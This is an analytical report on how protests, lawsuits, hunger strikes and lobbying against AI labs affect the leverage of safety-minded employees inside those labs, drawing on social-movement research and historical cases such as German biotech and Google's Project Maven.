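# Does outside activist pressure help or hurt safety-minded staff inside AI labs?

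## Who presses the labs, and what power safety staff have

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Some of their employees, and many people outside the companies, think that future systems could escape human control and do enormous damage, or even kill everyone. Some of these worried people have taken jobs at the companies, hoping to make the work safer. Others protest outside the offices, lobby legislators or run watchdog groups, which check whether AI companies have kept their promises and publish the results. The two groups overlap socially and often agree about the danger, but they disagree about where a worried person can do the most good and whether outside pressure gives worried employees more power or less.

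Safety staff are employees of an AI company who want it to be more cautious, whether or not they work on a safety team. For example, an engineer who builds training software and thinks the company is moving too fast is included. Safety staff's leverage is their ability to change the company's decisions.

Campaigners distinguish the inside game, which seeks change by working within a company or with its goodwill, from the outside game, which puts public, legal or political pressure on the company. Tactics range between the two. A researcher employed by the company is at the inside end. An independent testing group that can examine a model only with the company's permission is near that end too, because it needs to stay on good terms with the company. Open letters and lawful marches are further along, and blocking office doors is at the far end. Other movements have used the whole range. In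 animal welfare, the Humane League negotiates pledges with food companies and also holds protests, while activists from Direct Action Everywhere have broken into farms at night to film the conditions.

For most of the field's history, AI safety advocates worked inside institutions rather than pressing them from outside. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a 2025 article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, credits that approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Inside the companies, safety researchers won computing power for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order, and critics suspect the companies of "safetywashing", or using their safety teams for good publicity without slowing AI development.

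### The groups outside

PauseAI is a network of local groups that hold small, lawful protests, often outside AI companies' offices. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023. It wants a pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads the American branch. According to her profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the branch wants an international treaty for a pause that lasts until there is representative oversight and developers can proceed safely.

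StopAI split off from PauseAI in 2024. PauseAI says StopAI's founders left because it would not let them take illegal direct action. StopAI practises civil disobedience, including blockades. It grew out of the "No AGI" hashtag and still demands that nobody build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

ControlAI, also founded in 2023, buys advertising and lobbies rather than holding demonstrations. It has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. Transformer calls this closer to an inside game, which fairly describes ControlAI's dealings with Parliament. To a lab's managers, though, ControlAI is an outsider like the other groups, because it presses them through politicians.

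Two coalitions, Stop the AI Race and Ban RSI, joined these groups in 2026. Ban RSI opposes recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with little human work. On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, about a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco offices. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, gave the protest's main request as a government ban on RSI, voluntary restraint by the labs, or both.

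Ban RSI's request is milder than the placards suggest. It would let research continue at its present speed. The coalition's preferred rule would forbid large companies to use any AI more powerful than today's for AI research, even internally, except for safety work that clearly doesn't make systems more capable. Companies would have to build in safeguards against such use and attack them to show that they work. The coalition asks the labs themselves for a public plan to refrain from RSI, with steps that others can verify, and says explicitly that it is not asking any one lab to pause alone. A safety employee could argue for most of this in a meeting without proposing that the company shut down.

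### Where staff get their leverage

The most useful account of employees' power, Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), predates the current AI boom. It draws on trade union research, which defines bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side if it doesn't agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. Workers can quit ("exit") or complain and try to change things ("voice"). Voice is more effective when the employer believes that workers might quit.

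That makes scarce skills the first source of leverage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and that individual researchers therefore had a lot of power. Belfield cited starting pay packages of $300,000 to $500,000 as evidence that researchers were in short supply. Belfield also cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall. The theory fits the best-known success of the period, in which about 3,000 Google employees signed a 2018 letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Google announced within months that it would not renew it.

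AI specialists may not stay scarce. Belfield expected universities to train many more, which would weaken employees' position unless demand grew as fast, and estimates of the existing pool already ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. Automation is a newer threat to employees' leverage, because part of Belfield's argument was that an AI lab can't keep going with a skeleton crew. In a share prospectus passage that Ban RSI quotes, Anthropic warns of risks that will grow "as AI systems substantially automate AI research and development". A lab that reaches that point could lose much of its staff and keep operating, so recursive self-improvement would deprive safety staff of their strongest source of leverage.

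Money and belief also make the threat to quit less credible. Employees often own shares in the company. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025, acknowledged that equity can make a person less inclined to push in directions that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. Belief may be a stronger reason to stay. Zarkesh, who ran an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), about three months after leaving, that few people leave the company. Some of those who stay are presumably content, but a conscientious employee who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of the competitors also has a moral reason not to weaken it, and managers can count on that.

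Expertise gives safety staff a separate source of power, which works by persuasion. They design and interpret the tests managers use to judge whether a model will help someone make a weapon or deceive its overseers. Belfield treated AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what should be done. According to the research Belfield cites, such groups persuade best when the issue is uncertain, when they can reach the people deciding, when respected data exists, when they get involved early, and when they are more united than their opponents. Safety staff in a lab easily meet the first two conditions, but unity is harder because colleagues who want to release a model soon are often just as expert.

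Staff who get a hearing from the top of their company, which most workers never do, can still lose on the largest questions. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun about Anthropic employees who had begun asking whether the company should stop training better frontier models, even without a guarantee that rivals would do the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists.

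A formal role in release decisions could give safety staff more than an advisory voice. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for someone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Belfield applied the idea to military AI, arguing that the work doesn't happen if enough engineers refuse to do it. Refusal is less effective against the release of a finished model, because most of the labour is already done, so safety staff then hold a veto only if the rules give them one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards the company ties to different levels of AI capability, can give the people who run the required tests grounds for delaying a release that don't depend on anyone's goodwill. But a tester who only reports to the executive who decides is still an adviser. The company can also rewrite the policy, and Carlsmith lists the RSP's revision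 among the public controversies that have drawn criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community.

Finally, staff know things the public doesn't, such as test results, near misses, what the next model can do and how much of a promised budget arrived. Confidentiality terms limit how they can use this knowledge. Belfield noted that non-disclosure agreements tend to keep people quiet even after they leave, and that low union membership gives employers still more bargaining power. Some people get better terms. Carlsmith, who already wrote for the public, agreed with Anthropic before joining that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish freely on everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He still expected to be hampered by informal pressure, lack of time and readers' tendency to discount what a company employee says.

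All four sources are stronger when employees act together, and they may be doing that less. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that researchers and engineers at AI companies can change what their employers do, and that scholars have overlooked them because well-paid, mobile people seem to have little reason to resist. Reis also says that resistance appears to have declined in recent years, with companies taking on more military work and facing fewer objections. The evidence for that decline is thin, since it comes mostly from reports outside the academic literature, and Reis's essay is a position paper with no new data. Still, the essay bears on whether a larger workforce with less of the field's old shared culture would still act together, a question Belfield left open in 2020.

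### MIRI and the case against working inside

Even with this much power, safety staff have lost the confidence of some people who share their fears. One example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in alignment research. Its 2024 strategy update explained that it had changed course in 2023 because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made the subject respectable among policymakers, so government action looked more possible. MIRI kept some research going but put policy and public communication first. Later in 2024 it said outright that it wanted to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believed nothing less would be enough.

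If technical work can't succeed in time, then safety staff who do it at a company add little safety, while giving the company a stronger product and a better reputation. One reader replied under the announcement that MIRI would probably fail at politics and only discourage people from technical research.

Nate Soares of MIRI has since applied the argument to Anthropic's leaders. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he takes their stated position at face value: superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, the race can't be stopped, and a careful company should therefore be in it. He says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build the technology on those terms. He argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has a greater one, to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it, and that Anthropic's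 leaders aren't doing so. The essay leaves room for safety employees to act from inside, since one who pushed the company to campaign for a halt would be doing what Soares asks of its leaders.

*Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell post to the effective altruism community that speaks for PauseAI, calls people "deluded" if they think they can influence AI companies' agendas or values from within. Zarkesh, who tried to do so, is gentler about the people but shares the worry. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic hires altruists, and that altruists who believe their company is the best hope find it easier to justify compromises that keep it ahead. To Zarkesh, the bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed very high.

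### The case for working inside

Carlsmith is a useful source for the other side because he concedes so much. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and says that no actor, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should think and behave.

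He first argues that only a frontier company can set an example in how to test for danger, release evidence of danger that others will believe, and back regulation with the authority of a firm that will have to obey it. These things also help people who want to slow AI down, so working inside a company needn't conflict with restraint. He adds that many proposals for slowing AI are meant to buy time for learning how to make it safe, so somebody has to do that work. Some proposals, such as a very long global pause, aim to do without it for a good while, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely entirely on those. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but doesn't consider that question decisive. His own choice depends on whether his being there helps, and he knows people whose work he admires at companies he thinks are much worse.

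Carlsmith and Zarkesh come closest to disagreeing directly about what Anthropic would do if caution required a large sacrifice. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Zarkesh worked there for almost two years and came away less confident. Neither can settle the question, since the situation hasn't arisen in the form Carlsmith describes, but Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic handled smaller trade-offs is some evidence of how it would handle a larger one.

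### What would count as help or harm

A campaign can reduce the danger from AI without helping safety staff. If MIRI got the worldwide shutdown it wants, it would care little that lab employees had lost influence along the way. This report covers the narrower question of how pressure affects safety staff's leverage, and any effect should show up in four places.

The simplest form of power safety staff can have is resources: people, computing power, access to unreleased models, and time to test before a launch. These count only once safety staff receive them, since a company under pressure can quickly announce a budget it hasn't delivered. Safety staff can also have a say over releases. Good evidence of this is a delay, a changed product or a cancelled launch that they asked for. A new committee is weak evidence if it has never stopped anything.

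Whether safety staff stay is harder to interpret. A run of departures usually leaves a team with less experience and fewer allies in the next argument, but one resignation with a public warning might strengthen the people who remain, if managers fear another. It helps to know who replaced those who left and what became of the team. A company's record of keeping its commitments also needs careful interpretation, because the company can delete awkward promises from its policy and then honour all the rest. It is fairer to compare the company's conduct with the text as it stood when the company first made the promise.

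Timing alone can't show that activists caused any of this, because companies also react to rivals, regulators, investors and their own alarming test results. The evidence is stronger when managers or staff name the pressure as a reason, or when a similar company that did not face the pressure behaved differently. The four measures can also move in opposite directions. A campaign might lead a company to make a public commitment and, in the same month, lead its executives to stop confiding in the employees who had been quietly asking for that commitment.

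## How outside pressure could strengthen safety staff

Safety staff often know what they want their company to do but can't persuade it to make the necessary sacrifices. Outside pressure could help them by threatening the company with a loss. A legislature might pass a strict law, good graduates might take jobs elsewhere, business customers might choose a supplier with fewer scandals, or the company's reputation might suffer. Managers who expect such a loss look for a way to prevent it, often in a hurry. Safety staff may have one ready, such as a testing plan or a draft policy written months earlier.

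The process can fail at any step. Managers may not notice a small protest, or they may respond to a large one with advertising and lobbying. Safety staff may have no proposal ready, or none that would satisfy the protesters.

Protesters can't pass a law or cancel a contract themselves, so they have to influence the people who can. One PauseAI member, drawing on interviews, thinks five to ten personal letters can shift a legislator who has no settled view on a new issue. If that's right, a small group could make regulation noticeably more likely. Pressure on recruitment could help safety staff more directly, because their scarce skills are their main source of leverage. If a campaign makes a lab an awkward place to work, the lab will find it harder to replace people who leave, and managers will have more reason to take a threat to quit seriously.

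### The comparison with animal welfare

Holly Elmore of PauseAI made the campaigners' case in 2023, drawing on her experience in animal advocacy. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed the meat producer Tyson Foods' investment in a start-up growing meat from cells, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Elmore argues that the two approaches don't obstruct each other, and that food companies agree to voluntary welfare standards when the alternative looks worse. A company facing activists who break into farms may be glad to deal with a group that only wants larger cages.

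She thinks AI companies had little reason in 2023 to accept voluntary limits, but would have more if a sceptical public rewarded them for it. Her example was the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and depended on the labs for access. She argued that with enough public pressure, the labs might beg for such tests. The same reasoning applies to an employee who wants outside testers let in, because agreeing would help the lab calm the public, rather than just being a favour to a colleague.

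Elmore also argues that demanding a global pause makes milder policies, such as compulsory testing, seem respectable, and that companies would have to show AI is safe instead of waiting for critics to prove it dangerous. PauseAI members expect some future accident to make politicians act quickly, and they want the public to understand the danger beforehand so that the response is sensible. Another supporter of AI campaigning suggested starting with companies that lag on safety. That could help staff at the more careful labs, where managers can answer requests for caution by pointing to a less careful rival.

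Some of Elmore's readers had also seen animal advocacy up close, and their experience was different. One had met people who wouldn't listen to arguments about animal welfare because other vegans had sworn at them. Another, who campaigned for a ban on fur farming, kept hearing objections to activists who throw paint on coats, though the campaigner's own organisation had never done this. Elmore answered that people can dislike a radical group while moving towards its position, and then give the moderates the credit. Both accounts are plausible, and anecdotes can't show which is more common.

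### A rule for when managers adopt a measure

A simple rule makes the campaigners' argument easier to examine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Managers adopt a safety measure if

v + d × L ≥ c

where v is the value they see in the measure on their staff's advice, L is the outside loss they fear, d is the drop in the probability of that loss if they adopt the measure, and c is the measure's cost. Suppose the measure is an extra month of testing before a release, and its cost is 10.

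| Situation | v | d | L | v + d × L | Do managers adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | No |
| Pressure that the measure would ease | 6 | 0.3 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Pressure, but the measure would appease nobody | 6 | 0 | 20 | 6 | No |
| Pressure that also makes managers distrust staff | 3 | 0.3 | 20 | 9 | No |

In the second case, neither the advice nor the pressure would be enough alone, since each contributes only 6. Pressure has given safety staff leverage in that their advice now changes the decision.

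The third case is a warning to campaigners who will accept only a shutdown, because a company gains little by offering them less. But d also depends on regulators, recruits and customers. Although a month of testing won't stop StopAI's members from protesting, it might satisfy a senator who took up the issue after hearing from voters, or an engineer choosing between two job offers. Safety staff can raise d by proposing measures that such people would find convincing.

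In the fourth case, the protest has made managers trust their own staff less, perhaps because they suspect staff of siding with the protesters. Managers would then adopt the measure only if the feared loss rose above about 23. Louder protest could therefore make up for some of the distrust by raising the feared loss, although staff would deserve less of the credit for the result.

The rule applies to one measure at a time, but managers can choose among several. Suppose a safety pledge costs 1, lowers the probability of the loss by 0.2 and is worthless to safety staff. The pledge leaves the company 3 better off (0.2 × 20 − 1), compared with 2 for the month of testing (12 − 10). If managers want only one remedy, they will choose the pledge. Pressure helps safety staff most when outsiders can tell a real safeguard from a token one, which is part of the case for watchdog groups.

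### Radical groups and public opinion

Researchers have studied one part of Elmore's argument, the radical flank effect, in some detail. This is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable and negative if they discredit the whole movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights groups. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, Haines concluded that the more radical black organisations led white donors to give money to moderate ones such as the NAACP. One weakness of historical evidence like this is that radicals sometimes appear because the moderates succeeded.

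*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided that problem with two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. The researchers varied the group's tactics, from peaceful marches to blocking offices and dousing delivery trucks in blood, and separately varied whether it wanted better farms or an end to all use of animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. People who had first read about radical tactics rated their support for the moderate group at 5.25 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 among the others. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 on a 100-point scale. Both differences are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Republicans and Democrats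 reacted similarly.

The effect came from radical tactics. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This is a problem for Elmore's version of the argument, because PauseAI makes a radical demand but protests lawfully and quietly, so these results give little reason to expect it to make anyone else look moderate. StopAI's blockades are closer to the tactics that produced the effect. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably sharpened the contrast. In ordinary life, someone might hear about a blockade months before hearing about a safety researcher, and remember only that both were worried about AI.

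Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week by climbing its gantries. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time and could explain that rise. But people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, which is stronger evidence that the protests had an effect. Growing awareness was not linked to greater support for climate policies, which Social Change Lab takes as a sign that the summit wasn't responsible. This is reasonable but not decisive, since people who follow the news more closely might warm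 to a familiar charity without changing their minds about policy. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2024.

The radicals themselves usually lose support. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on reactions to tactics such as blocking highways and vandalising property, for causes from animal rights to opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in all (Dolan, 2020, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*). Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six and for its central cause in five. People saw the tactics as immoral, felt less connection to the activists and identified with them less, even when they shared the activists' politics. Activists may not expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business,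 all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and respondents believed such tactics would win the public over.

Two of the three researchers behind those experiments also worked on the radical flank study. The findings are compatible, because a blockade can make its organisers unpopular while making a politer group look better. Safety staff might hope to get a hearing while StopAI takes the blame. But the cause could suffer too, and the later studies differ on how often that happens.

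*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme actions lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax and did not benefit a moderate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but only lowered support for the radicals in an American one with 455. Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, found in a survey experiment that people disliked obstruction but did not significantly change their support for climate activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar pattern in two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in the UK.

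*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation rose over a month, articles became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future. So did comments at left-leaning outlets, but comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. None of the gains lasted. This suggests that whether a blockade of an AI lab helps safety staff could depend on the political leanings of the people the lab's managers fear or want to please.

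Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) concluded in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that Just Stop Oil hadn't turned the British public against climate policy, but they were less sure about its effect on support for the climate movement. Its clearest success was getting attention. In April 2023 its small disruptions received more press coverage than a London march at least a hundred times the size of its largest protest. The group also helped push new oil and gas licences up the political agenda, which made politicians take a public position on them. But the news database Factiva, which sorts articles by subject mainly with an algorithm, put stories about the group under civil unrest most often, followed by crime and legal action, and put almost as many under tennis as under climate change.

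All these experiments, surveys and media studies measure public opinion, or how people express it, and none of them concerns AI. Together they suggest that a positive radical flank effect is possible but small, and too unreliable for a lab employee to count on. Just Stop Oil's success in getting an issue onto the agenda better supports the campaigners' case. A politician who has to take a position on AI may start asking the labs questions, and managers may then need their safety staff to answer them.

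### What protest did inside German drug firms

Opinion studies cover only part of what matters to safety staff, because managers can ignore a popular protest or react to an unpopular one. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studied company decisions directly. It traced how a German movement against genetic engineering, led by environmentalists and the new Green Party, affected six drug firms from 1980 to 1990. The study drew on company documents, 295 newspaper articles and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

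Some of the largest firms cut back or moved their German biotechnology work, even though the movement had few of the usual means of influence. It didn't disrupt the firms' routine operations, start a consumer boycott or win over the main shareholders, and the law Germany eventually passed permitted most of what it opposed. Executives rejected its arguments in private as well as in public.

Weber and colleagues trace this to two changes inside the firms. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) quotes Weber's summary: "It was not about caving in or winning." First, biotechnology's supporters lost status. An executive who championed it risked being seen as bringing the company trouble, and some scientists didn't tell their children what they worked on because teachers would criticise them. Second, chemists whose skills the new methods threatened and executives who wanted the money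 for other divisions could cite public concerns about safety.

The second change was financial. Activists filed objections to building permits and sued over procedure, so firms couldn't predict when a plant would open. One executive estimated that going 50% over budget in development cut a drug's total return by 10%, whereas launching a year late cut it by 30%. Managers who had no sympathy for the protesters could therefore decide against building a plant in Germany on ordinary investment grounds.

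Safety staff at AI labs could likewise gain even if no manager agrees with the protesters, because pressure may weaken the colleagues who want to release a model quickly. It would also make the drawbacks of delay look smaller by comparison, which means a lower c in the rule above. But the comparison is imperfect because the Germans who benefited were rivals of biotechnology with their own budgets and careers to protect. Weber and colleagues found no scientists or corporate leaders who identified with the activists and took up their cause, so the study can't show what happens to employees who share the protesters' fears, as many safety staff do.

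The firms' responses also varied with the alternatives they had. Bayer and Hoechst made chemicals as well as drugs, so their executives could put the money into a safer business. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim concentrated on drugs, regarded biotechnology as essential to their future, and kept pursuing it. If AI companies follow the same pattern, pressure should work better on Google, which has a large advertising business, than on OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have little left without frontier AI.

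The comparison is imperfect because activists also concentrated on the big diversified firms, and the two Boehringers were in places with less protest. Schering is the most informative case. It was in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and largely stayed out of commercial biotechnology until its management changed in 1989. The new leaders saw Schering as primarily a drug company, began selling its chemical businesses and bought two American biotechnology firms in 1990, while local opposition continued.

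Protest is also limited because companies can move their work elsewhere. Hoechst decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, Bayer set up production in California, and BASF put its main research centre near Boston. The activists had changed where the companies did the work, and an AI lab under pressure could also move a risky project somewhere with less opposition.

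### Project Maven

The 2018 campaign against Project Maven, Google's contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, is the best-known case of inside and outside pressure working together at an AI company. Google staff were already arguing about the contract internally when the technology site Gizmodo revealed the company's role in March. In April the New York Times published an employee letter asking the company to leave "the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned, and academics outside the company wrote in support. Leaked emails then showed executives worrying about how the public would see the work.

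On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Gizmodo reported that she called the backlash terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence because a senior manager named the pressure as a reason.

In the Maven case, Google feared damage to its reputation and the loss of scarce researchers. Employees asked it to let one contract lapse, which would satisfy most of the people who were angry. Google would lose little money by agreeing, since the contract was small by its standards. A lab that agreed to stop training better models would give up far more, so Maven is weak evidence that the same pressure could win a request like that.

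Maven also differs from a PauseAI march because the employees objected first. Some of them leaked, and journalists and academics then made the internal dispute damaging for Google. Outsiders strengthened a demand that thousands of staff had already made, so managers could hardly dismiss it as coming from people who didn't understand the company. The victory was limited, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google's AI principles, published that June, also included a promise not to build AI for weapons, but Google removed it in 2025.

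## How outside pressure could weaken safety staff

The Google employees who opposed Maven had thousands of colleagues on their side. Safety staff are usually fewer, and outside pressure could leave them worse off. Managers might come to see cautious employees as allies of the company's critics. Employees who share the protesters' fears might take offence and stop listening to them. A violent threat might lead a company to cut its staff off from outsiders, and opponents of AI regulation might use one protester's behaviour to discredit all safety work. Critics of protest often treat these worries as one, but there is much more evidence for some than for others.

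### Suspicion from managers

The closest thing to direct evidence is Dario Amodei's reported advice to Anthropic's staff to ignore outside activists. It comes from Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In the passage Tadepalli quotes, Amodei gave this advice while turning down the employees who wanted to halt training, and assured them that Anthropic could control its speed without seriously damaging itself.

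Amodei, the chief executive, apparently connected his employees' request with outside campaigners and wanted the campaigners to have less influence. This is what critics of protest fear, but it doesn't show that the employees lost the argument because of the campaigners. In Sun's account, the company's reason was that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. Amodei would probably have given the same answer to employees who had never met an activist. His remark also suggests that activists were influencing some of his staff. It would be much stronger evidence of harm if a safety employee lost a budget or a place in a meeting because of links to a campaign.

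Safety staff at Anthropic could also lose influence because the company has grown. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 staff, and cautious employees could lose arguments because they are outnumbered. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

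OpenAI became more aggressive towards its critics in 2025. While fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to several non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they had links to Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the company had also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as reasonable questions about groups that had sided with Musk.

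When OpenAI subpoenaed outside critics, Joshua Achiam, who then led its mission alignment team, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Achiam did not report being punished, but employees who expect to be punished for defending outsiders will usually keep quiet. The subpoenas could therefore have made safety staff more careful about whom they spoke to, though they also led Achiam, a senior employee, to side with the critics in public.

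Lab employees have since become much bolder. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that by October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy. As with Maven, managers will find it hard to dismiss such demands as the work of outsiders. But employees who campaign under their own names need some confidence that managers won't retaliate.

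### Staff who take offence

Some people who favour public pressure still worry about its effect on sympathetic lab employees. In an online debate among effective altruists, one participant supported protests and a government moratorium on AI development but opposed "nuisance lawsuits", in which campaigners would help other groups, such as artists with copyright complaints, sue the labs. The participant thought the lawsuits would only slightly inconvenience the labs and would lead sympathetic employees to conclude that the campaigners weren't acting in good faith.

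An advocate of the lawsuits answered that years of good relations with the labs had helped the labs grow. The advocate argued that people who were afraid of annoying company leaders were accepting that the leaders held all the power, and wanted campaigners to copy animal welfare groups, which increase the pressure while they negotiate. The objector agreed that the old approach had relied too much on inside influence, and both concluded that campaigners should combine it with outside pressure.

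The argument that outside pressure weakens safety staff is strongest when a lawsuit's stated purpose isn't its real one. An Anthropic engineer might respect someone who says the company could kill everybody, but resent a copyright case whose backers care mainly about extinction. Still, an illustrator who wants payment for their work isn't acting in bad faith, whoever pays the lawyers. The German campaign against biotechnology suggests that procedural lawsuits can impose real costs, but those activists had no sympathetic employees whose support they could lose.

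Tadepalli thinks campaigners worry too much about offending staff. Writing two days after the Ban RSI protest of 19 November 2026, he complained that it had been too friendly to Anthropic. Some signs had inside jokes, and one reminded the company of its promise not to push the frontier. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only RSI. Tadepalli quotes another writer's report, in which a protester said it was hard to protest against people whom the protesters liked and respected. He feared the event would look like a family squabble to a reporter.

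Tadepalli considered whether a harsher protest might alienate safety-conscious employees and concluded that "they will understand". In 2022 he helped organise a strike by graduate students at the University of California. Many students liked their advisers and worried that striking would damage the relationship. The organisers explained that the dispute was with the university and wasn't personal, and every professor he spoke to accepted this.

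The comparison is encouraging, but the professors had less reason to feel accused because they hadn't set the students' pay. Anthropic's researchers build the models that the protesters want to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Employees would find it hard to see that as criticism only of management. Campaigners also hope that safety staff will keep arguing inside the labs for years, whereas the strike organisers didn't need the professors to keep arguing with the university after the strike.

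The November protest gives little evidence of how current staff would respond to a harsher one. At least one former insider wasn't offended, since Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, joined the protest. But Coxon was no longer on staff, and by Tadepalli's own description the organisers had held back.

### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike is lawful and endangers only the striker, but it can put more moral pressure on employees than a march, because they may pass the same hungry person every day. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. He delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, and his public statement called on the company's employees to help end the race. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), his protest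 inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to hold his own outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

When someone suggested that Reichstadter should have chosen a more reckless company, a supporter defended starting with Anthropic, saying that many of its employees cared about safety. A hunger striker at the entrance would therefore cause more argument inside than at a company where few did, and security guards removing him would cause still more. The supporter also believed that safety-conscious employees and Amazon, a major investor, had been the two main influences on Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. This is an unusually explicit plan for using protest to strengthen safety staff, but it was only a prediction, and Anthropic went on developing frontier models.

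A second hunger strike began there on 23 November 2026. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports that Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on his tenth day without food on 2 December. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, describes the main demand as an end to RSI at Anthropic. Callender listed eight conditions and would end the strike if the company met any one of them. One was to halt all AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Another, far cheaper, was to put the warning "AI might kill everyone" on its products, with an explanation of the danger. Another protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast.

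Anthropic already warned investors in its share prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee could reasonably ask why customers shouldn't get a similar warning. That makes the label a better request to raise in a meeting than the treaty budget. But a label wouldn't give safety staff more computing power, more testing time or any say over a release.

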